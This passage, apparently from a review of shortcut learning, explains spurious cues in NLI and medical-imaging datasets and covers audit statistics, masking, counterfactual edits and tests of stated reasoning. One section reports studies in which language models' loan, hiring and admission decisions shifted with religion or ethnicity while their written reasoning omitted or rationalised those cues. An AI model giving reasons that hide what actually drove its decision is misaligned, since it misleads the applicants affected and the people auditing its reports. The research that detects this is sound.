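HANS may exaggerate the problem, because it uses grammar that is rare in MultiNLI. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It got 56.2% right on HANS and 93.6% on similar pairs from MultiNLI. Unfamiliar grammar might reduce a model to guessing, but it doesn't easily explain the original study's scores, which were far below 50%.

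### Current language models

Models of this older type can still fail HANS. The fine-tuned baselines in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labeled 94.7% of HANS pairs "entailment". Large language models differ because developers rarely train them on a single dataset like MultiNLI.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on sentence pairs with every noun deleted. People find many of these pairs difficult or impossible to label. The study measured how much of each model's advantage over chance remained without the nouns. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and chance is 33.3%, it keeps (60 − 33.3) ÷ (90 − 33.3), or 47%, of its advantage.

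The models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI, but 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. It answered only 400 questions from each task, so we can't conclude much about reasoning models.

The models might have done better on MultiNLI because they had memorized it. To rule this out, the researchers created 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some of the hypotheses imitated MultiNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. When they removed grammatical words such as "not" instead, the pattern reversed. Current models can therefore still use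 the cues that researchers found in 2018, at least when most of the real evidence is missing. It is harder to say how much they use these cues when they can read the full sentences.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers also contain give-away words. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on those written by people, so different models may produce similar cues.

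### A statistic for a single cue

An auditor can search for give-away words by checking whether each word occurs with one label more often than chance would explain. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, do this with a standard formula:

z = (p − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n).

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p is the share of those appearances with a particular label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word were uninformative. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. If a word appears in 200 hypotheses and 140 of them are contradictions, then p is 0.7, √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) is 0.0333, and z is (0.7 − 0.333) ÷ 0.0333, or about 11.

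An audit of thousands of words will find some large z values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number, so z must be about 5 or more. The table shows how z depends on the strength of a correlation and the number of examples.

| Appearances | Contradictions | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 3.5 |
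| 200 | 140 | 70% | 11 |
| 20,000 | 7,200 | 36% | 8 |

The word in the top row might be a strong cue, but there is too little data to be sure. The word in the bottom row almost certainly correlates with contradiction, but a model would gain very little by using it. A high z is therefore evidence that a correlation exists, and an auditor should look at p to see how useful the correlation is.

Even weak correlations seem to influence models. Gardner and colleagues gave one model single words instead of sentences. For each SNLI label, the model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. Single words are very unnatural inputs, so the effect could be different in full sentences.

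The same formula works for a marker on an X-ray, where n is the number of films with the marker and p₀ is the disease rate in the whole dataset. The formula assumes the examples are independent, so 200 films of the same 20 patients would make z much too large.

### When the correlated word is real evidence

Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. For example, "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. If the word alone predicts the label, a model can do well without understanding how the words combine.

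They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose a word should be equally common with each of two labels. If the writers discard a fraction r of the examples that combine the word with the first label, the second label's share of the remaining examples containing that word rises from 1/2 to 1 ÷ (2 − r). With r = 0.5, it is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way makes z larger but doesn't change this share.

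Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the statistic doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of words. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will be correlated with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Identifying this difference requires knowledge of the subject as well as the correlations.

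Joshi and colleagues add that a word can be necessary evidence without being sufficient. If a premise states that a sum grows over time, "The sum will not grow" contradicts it, but "The sum will grow" does not. A good model should therefore change its answer when "not" is deleted, and it makes a mistake only if it treats "not" as enough to establish a contradiction. A film director's name, in contrast, should make no difference to whether a review is positive.

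Removing every correlation would not be a good solution either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four tiny reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so z is 0 for every word. A model can still memorize the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". But if the designers also balanced every pair of words, the model would have nothing left to learn.

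Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Medicine is closer to this case. If an opacity and a corner marker each appeared on 200 films, 140 of them with pneumonia, they would have the same z-statistic, but only the marker would be a shortcut. The statistic can therefore list candidate shortcuts, but a radiologist has to sort them.

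### Predicting the diagnosis from the metadata

For medical images, an auditor can try to predict the label from metadata alone, such as the hospital, scanner or date. The hospital-only rule for pneumonia, for example, had an AUC of 0.861. Public collections often lack this metadata, but an auditor can sometimes reconstruct it.

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, audited a popular collection of 7,216 brain MRI images that combines three older datasets without recording which image came from which. Asare matched the images to the originals by comparing compact digital fingerprints. Nearly all the test images without a tumour matched the Br35H dataset.

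| Matched source | Test images with a tumour | Test images without a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Br35H | 96 | 391 |
| Other or unknown | 1,104 | 9 |

A rule that labels images from Br35H "no tumour" and all others "tumour" would be right for 1,495 of the 1,600 images (93.4%) without using any information about the brain. Labelling every image "tumour" would be right for only 75%.

The audit also found near-copies of 36% of the test images in the training data. Recognizing a familiar image is another way for a model to get the right answer without making a diagnosis. Six models had test accuracies between 94.5% and 95.6% on the harder task of also naming the type of tumour. Their accuracies were between 90.3% and 91.7% on the 773 images with no near-copy and no known patient in common with the training data.

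### Testing within groups

A metadata baseline measures how much a cue could contribute. Researchers can find out whether a model can do without the cue by testing it on images that all have the same value of the cue. This test goes beyond a data audit because it uses the model's answers.

Asare's results allow a rough version of this test for one of the six models, EfficientNetV2-M. It classified all 400 tumour-free images correctly, so its 38 mistakes on Br35H images were all among the 96 that showed a tumour. It got 40% of those wrong, but made only one mistake on 305 tumour images from another source. We would expect this if the model associated Br35H with healthy brains. However, judging by its scores, it labelled a tumour image as tumour-free only about 23 times in the whole test, so in at least 15 of the 38 mistakes it confused one type of tumour with another. The Br35H images may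 also be harder to classify or have less reliable labels.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that Dawood, Minhas and colleagues used group testing on a larger scale in a 2026 study of more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They examined models that predict a tumour's molecular properties, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, from microscope images. This mutation often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, so a model could learn to recognize MSI and use it to predict the mutation.

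Testing within groups would expose this. Suppose 60 of 100 tumours with MSI have the mutation, compared with 45 of 900 tumours without MSI. A model that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information about the mutation would have an overall AUC of 0.76. Within either group, it would give every tumour the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5.

In the real data, accuracy fell substantially within groups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, was right about 75% of the time. This comparison is particularly useful to a hospital because it shows how little the models add to what the pathologists know.

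A drop in accuracy within a group doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade resemble each other, so they may be harder to tell apart even for a model that uses the right evidence. Microsatellite instability (MSI) is also a real biological feature of the tumour, unlike a scanner's contrast. It is a shortcut here because treatment can depend on the mutation itself, and some patients have only one of the two.

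### Blacking out the lungs

Researchers can also remove the part of an image that a doctor would need and measure how much accuracy remains. This is a partial-input test, like training a hypothesis-only classifier or asking a benchmark question without its image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) applied it to 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset. They blacked out either the lungs or everything else, following the outline of the lungs in some versions and a rectangle around them in others.

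Models trained and tested on X-rays with the whole rectangle removed still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A model trained on complete X-rays had an AUC for effusion of 0.86 when tested with the lungs blacked out and 0.47 when tested with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident who looked at images without the lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease. One of these was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

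A model trained on masked images can do well only if the remaining pixels contain something that predicts the label. If a model trained on complete images still does well when the lungs are masked, it has learned to use some of that information. The result of 0.47 with only the lungs visible is harder to interpret because the model had never seen images like these in training.

Some of the high scores may not come from shortcuts. Fluid around a lung may lie outside the lung's outline, which could explain why the AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.91 when the model could see the whole rectangle. A black rectangle also shows the size and position of the lungs it covers. Still, the resident's difficulty suggests that little of the remaining information was the kind doctors normally use.

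Sourget and colleagues got a more reassuring result for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Without the disc, models did at best slightly better than chance. With only the disc, the AUC was 0.78. But the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma, may have served as a cue. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the model trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. Masking can't expose a shortcut inside the region a doctor would examine.

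### Cues that predict the label perfectly

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) investigated which of the available cues a model learns. They trained models to recognize slices containing a tumour in breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients. For each cue, they chose the training data so that the cue predicted the label perfectly. For instance, all the slices with a tumour came from 1.5-tesla scanners, and all those without came from 3-tesla scanners. The validation data had the same link, but the test data did not. The table gives the accuracy of one model, ResNet-50.

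| Cue linked to the label | Accuracy with the link | Accuracy without the link |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Scanner's magnetic field | 99% | 52% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |
| Patient's ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Planned type of surgery | 70% | 74% |

A metadata audit would have given all five cues a perfect score, but the models relied on them to very different degrees. They learned the magnetic field almost completely, although the researchers could not see the difference between the two kinds of scan. Surgery type had little effect, perhaps because it is hard to infer from an image. The numbers of patients and images varied between experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The results for the magnetic field and image orientation held up in ten repetitions with different patients.

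An audit can't replace a test of the model, and a person looking at the images can't reliably guess which cues the model will use.

### Automated audits

Checking one word or one metadata field at a time misses cues that combine several properties. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for such combinations in text datasets, such as the relative length of the premise and hypothesis. Its statistical checks filter out candidates that do not predict the label.

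*UNMASK* compares its audit with simpler ones by training BERT to avoid the cues each method found, then testing it on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer. Accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, about 40% after an audit of single words and 54.3% after *UNMASK*'s audit. Asking a language model to suggest cues, without the statistical checks, also gave about 40%. The advantage is uncertain because *UNMASK*'s result had a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three training runs, and the simpler audits had only one run each.

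For medical images, automation has made more progress in tracing where the data came from. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared the fingerprints of about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates, often because one dataset had included another under a new name. Other researchers can check their own scans against these fingerprints on a public website. This can reveal that two datasets overlap, but someone still has to find out which hospital or scanner produced the images.

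### Cues that an audit misses

A partial-input test that finds nothing does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, as Feng and colleagues argued in 2019. For example, a classifier that reads only the hypothesis cannot detect word overlap with the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, so "entailment" is the correct label for about 96% of hypotheses with this property. Similarly, a hospital's marker might predict pneumonia only on portable X-rays, and an audit that tested the marker and the scanner separately could miss this pattern.

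Audits of metadata also miss cues that nobody recorded. If a hospital changed its image compression but kept no record of the date, auditors have no column to test. Masking sometimes shows that an unknown cue exists, as it did for the chest X-rays, but it doesn't identify the cue.

For large models, auditors often can't see the training data. Only two of the eight language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested had public pre-training data. A search of an earlier version of that data found 21% of MultiNLI's premises but very few of its longer hypotheses. Such a search can show that a model was probably trained on a text, but not which cues predicted the labels in the rest of its training data.

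A hospital that buys a closed vision-language model can audit its own X-rays to find which cues predict the label there. If the model learned elsewhere to associate a type of scanner with pneumonia, the audit may miss it, because the scanner might not predict pneumonia at this hospital.

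## Counterfactual tests that change the cue and keep the disease

A data audit can show which cues predict pneumonia in a hospital's films, but not which of them a model relies on. A counterfactual test can show this for one cue at a time. The tester makes two versions of each input that differ only in the suspected cue, gives both to the model and counts how many answers change in each direction. The hint experiments used this design, with a hint in the question as the cue.

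### Counting changed answers

Suppose a hospital makes two copies of each of 1,000 chest X-rays, one with its corner marker and one without. A model then diagnoses all 2,000 images.

| | "Pneumonia" with the marker | "No pneumonia" with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" without the marker | 280 | 20 |
| "No pneumonia" without the marker | 60 | 640 |

The answer stayed the same on 920 films. On the other 80, the marker turned the answer positive 60 times and negative 20 times. The net effect is (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

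McNemar's test, which also served in the experiments with image cues, shows whether chance could explain this imbalance. If the marker had no effect, each of the 80 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eighty tosses give 40 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √80 ÷ 2, or about 4.5. Sixty is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and the test's statistic is the square of that distance:

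χ² = (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 20.

Chance would produce a value this large about eight times in a million.

Pairing gives the test most of its power. Suppose the hospital had instead compared 1,000 marked films with 1,000 unmarked films of other patients, and the model had called 340 of the marked films and 300 of the unmarked ones positive. The difference would still be 4 percentage points, but chance would produce a gap that large about once in 18 tries, because the two groups of patients differ in many other ways.

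A net effect can also hide reliance. If 40 answers had changed in each direction, the net effect would be zero even though the marker might have mattered on many films. To check for this, the tester can run identical copies of each film. If identical copies get different answers on only 10 of the 1,000 films, then 80 changes are a sign of reliance, whatever their direction.

If the model's reasoning gives the marker as a reason in 6 of the 80 changed cases, the mention rate is 7.5%. The true rate could be higher, because some changes may be noise. If all 20 negative changes are noise, about 20 of the positive ones probably are too, and the marker decided only about 40 answers. Even if all six mentions fall among those 40, the rate is only 15%.

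### An automated search for unmentioned cues

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for decisions based on text. They searched for what they call unverbalized biases, where a "bias" is any systematic shift in a model's decisions, fair or unfair.

For a cue c and an input x, let x⁺ be a version that adds or strengthens the cue, and x⁻ a version that removes or weakens it. The model's decision M is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". The changed decisions form two sets:

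- D⁺ contains the inputs where M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0.
- D⁻ contains the inputs where M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1.

The cue is an unverbalized bias if the sizes of D⁺ and D⁻ differ significantly by McNemar's test and the model's reasoning cites the cue in no more than 30% of the cases in the two sets. A citation in the reasoning for either version counts. Dismissing the cue, for example by writing that religion is not a factor, also counts as citing it, so this count is broader than the mention rate. Merely repeating the cue from the application does not count.

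To find candidate cues, the researchers sorted the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and showed three from each group to OpenAI's o3. They did not show it the tested model's answers. o3 proposed cues that might sway a biased person and wrote instructions for adding and removing each one. A second language model wrote the pairs of inputs, and a third judged whether the two versions in each pair differed only in the cue.

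The researchers dropped any cue that the tested model already cited in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. They tested the remaining cues in stages, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the number each time. After each stage, they dropped cues that the model cited in its reasoning in more than 30% of the changed cases.

The researchers corrected for testing many cues in the same way as the auditors who searched SNLI for give-away words. They divided their significance threshold, here 0.05, by the number of cues (the Bonferroni correction), so with 50 cues, each cue needs a p-value of 0.001 or lower.

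Checking the results after every stage creates more chances for a false alarm, so the early thresholds were much stricter:

αₛ = 2 × (1 − Φ(z ÷ √t)).

Here αₛ is the threshold at a given stage, t is the share of the inputs used so far, z is the number of standard deviations required at the end, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A final threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a z of 3.29. After a quarter of the inputs, an effect must reach 3.29 ÷ 0.5, or about 6.6 standard deviations, to end the test early. The researchers also stopped testing a cue when its simulated chance of reaching significance was below 1%. Together, the two rules cut the cost by about a third.

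### Loans, jobs and university places

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have newer successors. The models decided whether to interview 1,336 job applicants, approve 2,500 loans and admit 1,500 students. Every model had at least one bias that its stated reasoning didn't mention, with effects between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. The most common biases favoured women and ethnic minorities. Some models also approved more loans when the application used formal or error-free English, and one preferred job applicants whose résumés mentioned Spanish.

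The loan test used pairs of applications that differed in one sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the reasoning treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one version and as a minor concern in the other.

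Another pair of applications described a janitor with an annual income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, the same model wrote that the income was far too high for a janitor, cited suspected fraud and rejected him. When it called him African American, the model described the income as strong and approved the loan. A reader who saw only one of the explanations would have little reason to suspect that ethnicity had affected the decision.

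The search found only a few unmentioned cues among the many that affected the decisions. In a comparison of two related models on loans, 107 cues significantly affected one model and 99 the other, and the reasoning cited about 97% of them often enough to rule them out as unmentioned. This group probably includes most cues that people would accept as reasons, such as credit history. In hint experiments, reasoning models have often mentioned the hint much more than ordinary models. Here the model trained to reason before answering did no better than the other, so that advantage may not extend to cues that occur naturally in the input.

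A model that mentions a cue more often isn't necessarily less biased. For one cue, Grok 4.1 Fast commented on race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. This helps explain why the search flagged so few unmentioned biases in Grok.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed another model to favour certain applicants and either hide the bias or state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly ruled out all 40 stated ones. It missed six because the language model that judged the reasoning mistook related words for a citation. However, an instructed bias may be easier to detect than one learned in training, because the instruction applies to every case.

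### Adapting the search to medical images

For X-rays, a diagnosis of "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" can replace the loan decision, and the statistics stay the same. Proposing cues is harder. A vision-language model could suggest markers, tubes or text from the films, but it probably would not suggest a slight difference in image compression. A data audit could add cues from the metadata, such as the scanner or the date.

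Images are also harder to edit than text. A language model can delete a sentence from a loan application, but removing a marker from a medical image means inventing the pixels behind it. When Wang and colleagues removed arrows and boxes from medical images, they located each mark, edited only a small crop around it and pasted the result back, so the rest of the image stayed the same. A model then checked each edit for traces of the mark, new artefacts and lost medical content. Human reviewers accepted 45 of the 46 edits they sampled.

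Wang and colleagues did not try to erase tubes, implants and other devices, because this could alter the medical content of the image. They preferred to exclude questions whose answers could be inferred from such a device. This is a serious limitation for testing reliance on chest drains. A radiologist would have to confirm that erasing a drain had left the signs of the collapsed lung intact.

As with a data audit, a radiologist would have to separate the shortcuts from legitimate features that the reasoning may have left out.

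### Adding symbols to X-rays

Adding a cue is easier than removing one. In 2022, Palepu and Beam stamped symbols on test X-rays and found that the predictions of a classifier trained on similarly marked X-rays followed the symbols almost completely. They then trained it further on a small set of unmarked X-rays from another collection and repeated the test. They did the same with a model that had first learned to match marked X-rays to their written reports. The table gives the average AUC.

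| Model | No symbols | Symbol on films with the disease | Symbol on films without the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, before training on unmarked films | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Classifier, after training on unmarked films | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-report model, after training on unmarked films | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The extra training barely reduced the classifier's reliance on the symbols. This makes sense, because training on films without symbols doesn't penalize a model for how it responds when a symbol appears. So a hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own clean films can't assume that an old shortcut is gone. The model trained on reports relied on the symbols less, perhaps because the reports describe the disease and never mention the symbols.

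### Scanning the same slide on five machines

Sometimes a tester can change a cue without editing the image. The tissue slides in the earlier comparison of Dutch hospitals differed in more than the scanner, so nobody could be sure what caused the differences in a model's features. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, avoided this problem by scanning the same 384 breast-cancer slides on five machines, so the tissue and stain were identical in every comparison.

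One study tested 14 networks that turn tissue images into features. For each network, it trained classifiers on a separate public collection to predict properties of the tumour, such as its grade and whether it had receptors for certain hormones. The classifiers' AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but they often gave the same slide a different probability, and sometimes a different diagnosis, when the scanner changed.

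AUC can miss a scanner's effect on a classifier's scores because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the slides. Suppose one scanner raises every score by 0.1. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a slide that scored 0.45 now scores 0.55 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. A hospital that replaced its scanner could therefore get different diagnoses with no change in AUC.

Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the five diagnoses of each slide agreed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task. A high kappa can be misleading when one answer is much more common. Only 8.8% of the tumours were positive for the protein HER2, so a classifier could be consistent by almost always predicting "negative". One weak network, trained on ordinary photographs,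 seems to have benefited from this.

Two of the scanners were the same model, and predictions for them were nearly identical, so rescanning alone was unlikely to explain the larger differences between other scanners.

These results show that the scanner affects the answers, but not that any classifier had learned to use it as a shortcut for a disease. Learning that shortcut would require the scanner to predict the diagnosis in the training data. The scanners also differ in colour, resolution and compression at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

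### Changing the disease and keeping the question

The reverse test changes the evidence of disease. A model that relies on that evidence should then change its answer, but one that relies on the question's wording or an unchanged cue should not.

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced the image in each question with a very similar one that changed the correct answer. Across four versions of an open vision-language model, this lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones.

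The medical result looks worse than it is. In a smaller test, the basic version of the model answered only 56.5% of medical questions correctly with the right image. If it did equally well on every image, all the questions were yes-or-no, and the swapped image reversed the right answer, the model would still give the old answer 43.5% of the time. Its measured accuracy would then fall by only 13 points. The swapped images may also have been too similar to the originals. Image pairs selected the same way for training had similarity scores as high as 1.00, the maximum. The selection rule required a different answer but not the same question, so the old answer could still be correct for the new image.

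Zafar and colleagues also trained a model to change its answer after such a swap. Its accuracy with the correct images rose by 6.7 points, but learning to pass this counterfactual test did not make it more sensitive to the image in another. When they cut the images into squares and shuffled the squares, the trained model kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% before the training.

Swapping the whole image changes the patient, the scanner and everything else along with the disease. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, made a more precise edit, erasing lesions that experts had outlined and filling the gaps with matching tissue. For each control image, Gurram used the same tool to make an edit of the same shape elsewhere on the tissue. Gurram then asked models whether the finding was present.

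The evidence sensitivity gap is the share of erased images on which a model denies the finding or refers the case to a doctor, minus the same share for images with the control edit. If a model does this on 60% of the erased images and 15% of the controls, its gap is 0.45. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0.

| Model | Erased findings still reported | Findings reported in healthy images | Evidence sensitivity gap |
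|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |
| MedScope-4B | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The control images show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the fewest erased findings only because it hardly ever confirmed a finding in the edited images, whether or not the lesion was there. MedScope-4B, a small model, had an advantage here because Gurram trained it on similar edited images. On a new set of X-rays, it initially missed all 48 collapsed lungs, probably in part because the first stage of its training had included only four images of the condition. A model can therefore respond well to edits of familiar diseases and still fail to detect another.

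### Whether the edit changes only the cue

All of these tests assume that nothing relevant changed except the cue, which is difficult to ensure even in text. Arcuschin and colleagues' judge rejected 235 of 556 proposed cues (42%) because too few of the pairs isolated the cue. One proposal was to test whether models prefer longer résumés, but the longer versions also listed more achievements. Another was to replace an elite university with a community college, which often also changed the level of the degree.

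An edit meant to remove disease from a medical image may leave it there. Gurram showed edited and unedited images to two trainee physicians without telling them which were which. They could hardly tell the difference, but they reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Some of the findings that models reported in erased images may therefore have been real. The edits were most convincing in colonoscopy, where leading commercial models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

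A blinded reading by doctors is the best available check that an edit has left the signs of disease unchanged. For an edit to a corner marker, radiologists would read the original and edited versions of a sample of films. The tester would discard the edit if their diagnoses differed more between the two versions than between repeat readings of the same film.

The wrong answers that models switch to can also help show whether they relied on a cue. Wang and colleagues studied some exam questions in which the correct option was the longest and most specific. When they lengthened some of the wrong options, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points across 306 questions. Models chose the edited options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often, whereas general confusion should have spread the errors over all the wrong options. The new wording may have made some wrong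 answers more plausible, but the result fits reliance on length better than general confusion.

### When a model reacts to the edit itself

A model may also change its answer because the edited image looks unusual. Gurram trained one version of a model on images with erased lesions but no control images, and it learned to treat any edit as a sign that the lesion was absent. When an editing tool not used in training altered a different part of the image, this version reported 43.2% of the remaining lesions as absent. Adding control images to the training reduced this rate to 16–23%.

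Commercial models can react to editing without such training. In a smaller set of 125 cases, Gemini 4 Argon still reported 32.8% of lesions erased with one tool but only 8.8% of those erased with another, whose smooth patches it identified as edits. Testing with only the second tool would have suggested that the model was very sensitive to the disease.

The same kind of control works for a marker. The tester could erase a patch of the same size from the opposite corner. If removing the marker changes 80 answers and removing the other patch changes 70, most of the 80 changes were probably caused by the editing itself. If removing the other patch changes only 10, the marker is a much better explanation. Getting the same result with a second editing tool would strengthen that explanation.

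Another solution is to use only real images. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) tests a report-writing model by giving it another patient's scans. A second test reverses the order of a patient's two scans but leaves the earlier report unchanged. A model that uses the scans should then describe the opposite change or at least do worse, while one that copies from the earlier report should hardly be affected. These inputs look natural, but they change far more than one cue. Rescanning a slide avoids both unnatural images and these extra changes, but only for cues that come from the scanner.

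### Cues that nobody thought to test

A counterfactual test can find reliance only on a cue that someone has proposed. The automated search has the same limitation, and it can also miss a cue in one run that it found in another. Arcuschin and colleagues ran it five times on one model's loan decisions. It found a gender bias every time, preferences for formal language and good English four times, and a preference for minority applicants only twice. It never found opposite biases in different runs. A single run that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

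Image generators could help find cues that people overlook. A generator can make a small change that reverses a classifier's answer, and a person can then look at what changed, without having to choose a cue first. *DeCoDEx* (2024) added a black dot to chest X-rays so that the dot correlated with the label, and trained a classifier on them. An ordinary generator mostly changed the dot and left the disease alone. The researchers corrected this with a second model that detects the dot, because they wanted to show how the disease looks. The uncorrected output is more useful for finding shortcuts, because it points to the dot without anyone having suggested it. The dot was easy to see, but a person might not notice if the generator slightly changed the film's contrast.

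A classifier's output on a generated image can also be hard to interpret. *PRISM* (2025) describes a generator that removes medical devices from chest X-rays. A classifier trained to detect devices still reported them afterwards. The researchers think the classifier treated fluid around the lung as a sign of a device, because the two often occurred together in the training data. But the generator could also have left faint traces of the device that people can't see, in which case the classifier would be detecting those traces rather than relying on a shortcut.

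### Small effects need many pairs

A test with too few pairs can miss a real effect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest net effect that McNemar's test would detect 80% of the time if one-fifth of the answers changed. The table gives the effect in percentage points.

| Pairs | One cue tested (threshold 0.05) | 50 cues tested (threshold 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
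| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

For a single cue, the smallest detectable effect is roughly 2.8 × √(share of answers that changed ÷ number of pairs), so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. In the invented marker example, 8% of the answers changed across 1,000 pairs, so the test could detect an effect of about 2.5 points. A test on 234 films, as Palepu and Beam used, is easily large enough to detect a classifier that follows a symbol almost every time, but it could miss a marker that changes one diagnosis in 30.

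A hospital should report a negative result as an upper limit on the marker's effect, such as "no net effect larger than 3 percentage points." The result doesn't show that the model ignores the marker. The limit also applies only to the films tested. Suppose the marker raises the rate of pneumonia diagnoses by 30 points on portable films but has no effect on others. If one film in ten is portable, the overall effect is 3 points. Adding portable films to the test would reveal the effect with far fewer films than adding films at random.

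### Cues that act together

Changing one cue at a time can miss a shortcut when the model can rely on another cue instead. For example, if a model answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects either the hospital's marker or the hospital's image compression, removing only the marker from an image that has both won't change the answer.

| | Hospital's compression | Other compression |
|---|---|---|
| Marker present | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
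| Marker removed | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |

If a model relies entirely on the hospital and can recognize it from either the marker or the compression, changing only one of them on that hospital's films would not change the model's output. Separate tests of the two cues would therefore both be negative. This is a realistic concern, because the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize hospitals could do so from many different parts of a film.

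To check whether the effect of one cue depends on another, a tester can try all four combinations, with each cue present or absent. The number of tests grows quickly, since ten cues form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, and each added test makes the threshold for significance stricter. Changing all the suspected cues at once takes fewer tests. If the answers change, the tester can restore the cues in groups to find which ones matter. If the answers stay the same, the model probably doesn't rely on any combination of those cues, at least on the films tested, unless their effects cancel out.

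## Testing whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning

Another kind of test edits the model's stated reasoning and leaves the image unchanged, so it doesn't require a suspected cue as a counterfactual test does. For example, if a model writes that the right lower lobe shows an opacity and then answers "pneumonia", a tester can change the sentence to say that the lobe is clear and see whether the answer changes.

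A language model generates each piece of its output based on the text before it, so the tester can replace the original reasoning with the edited version and let the model continue to its answer. The test doesn't work for reasons that a model writes after its answer, because they come too late to affect it.

### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

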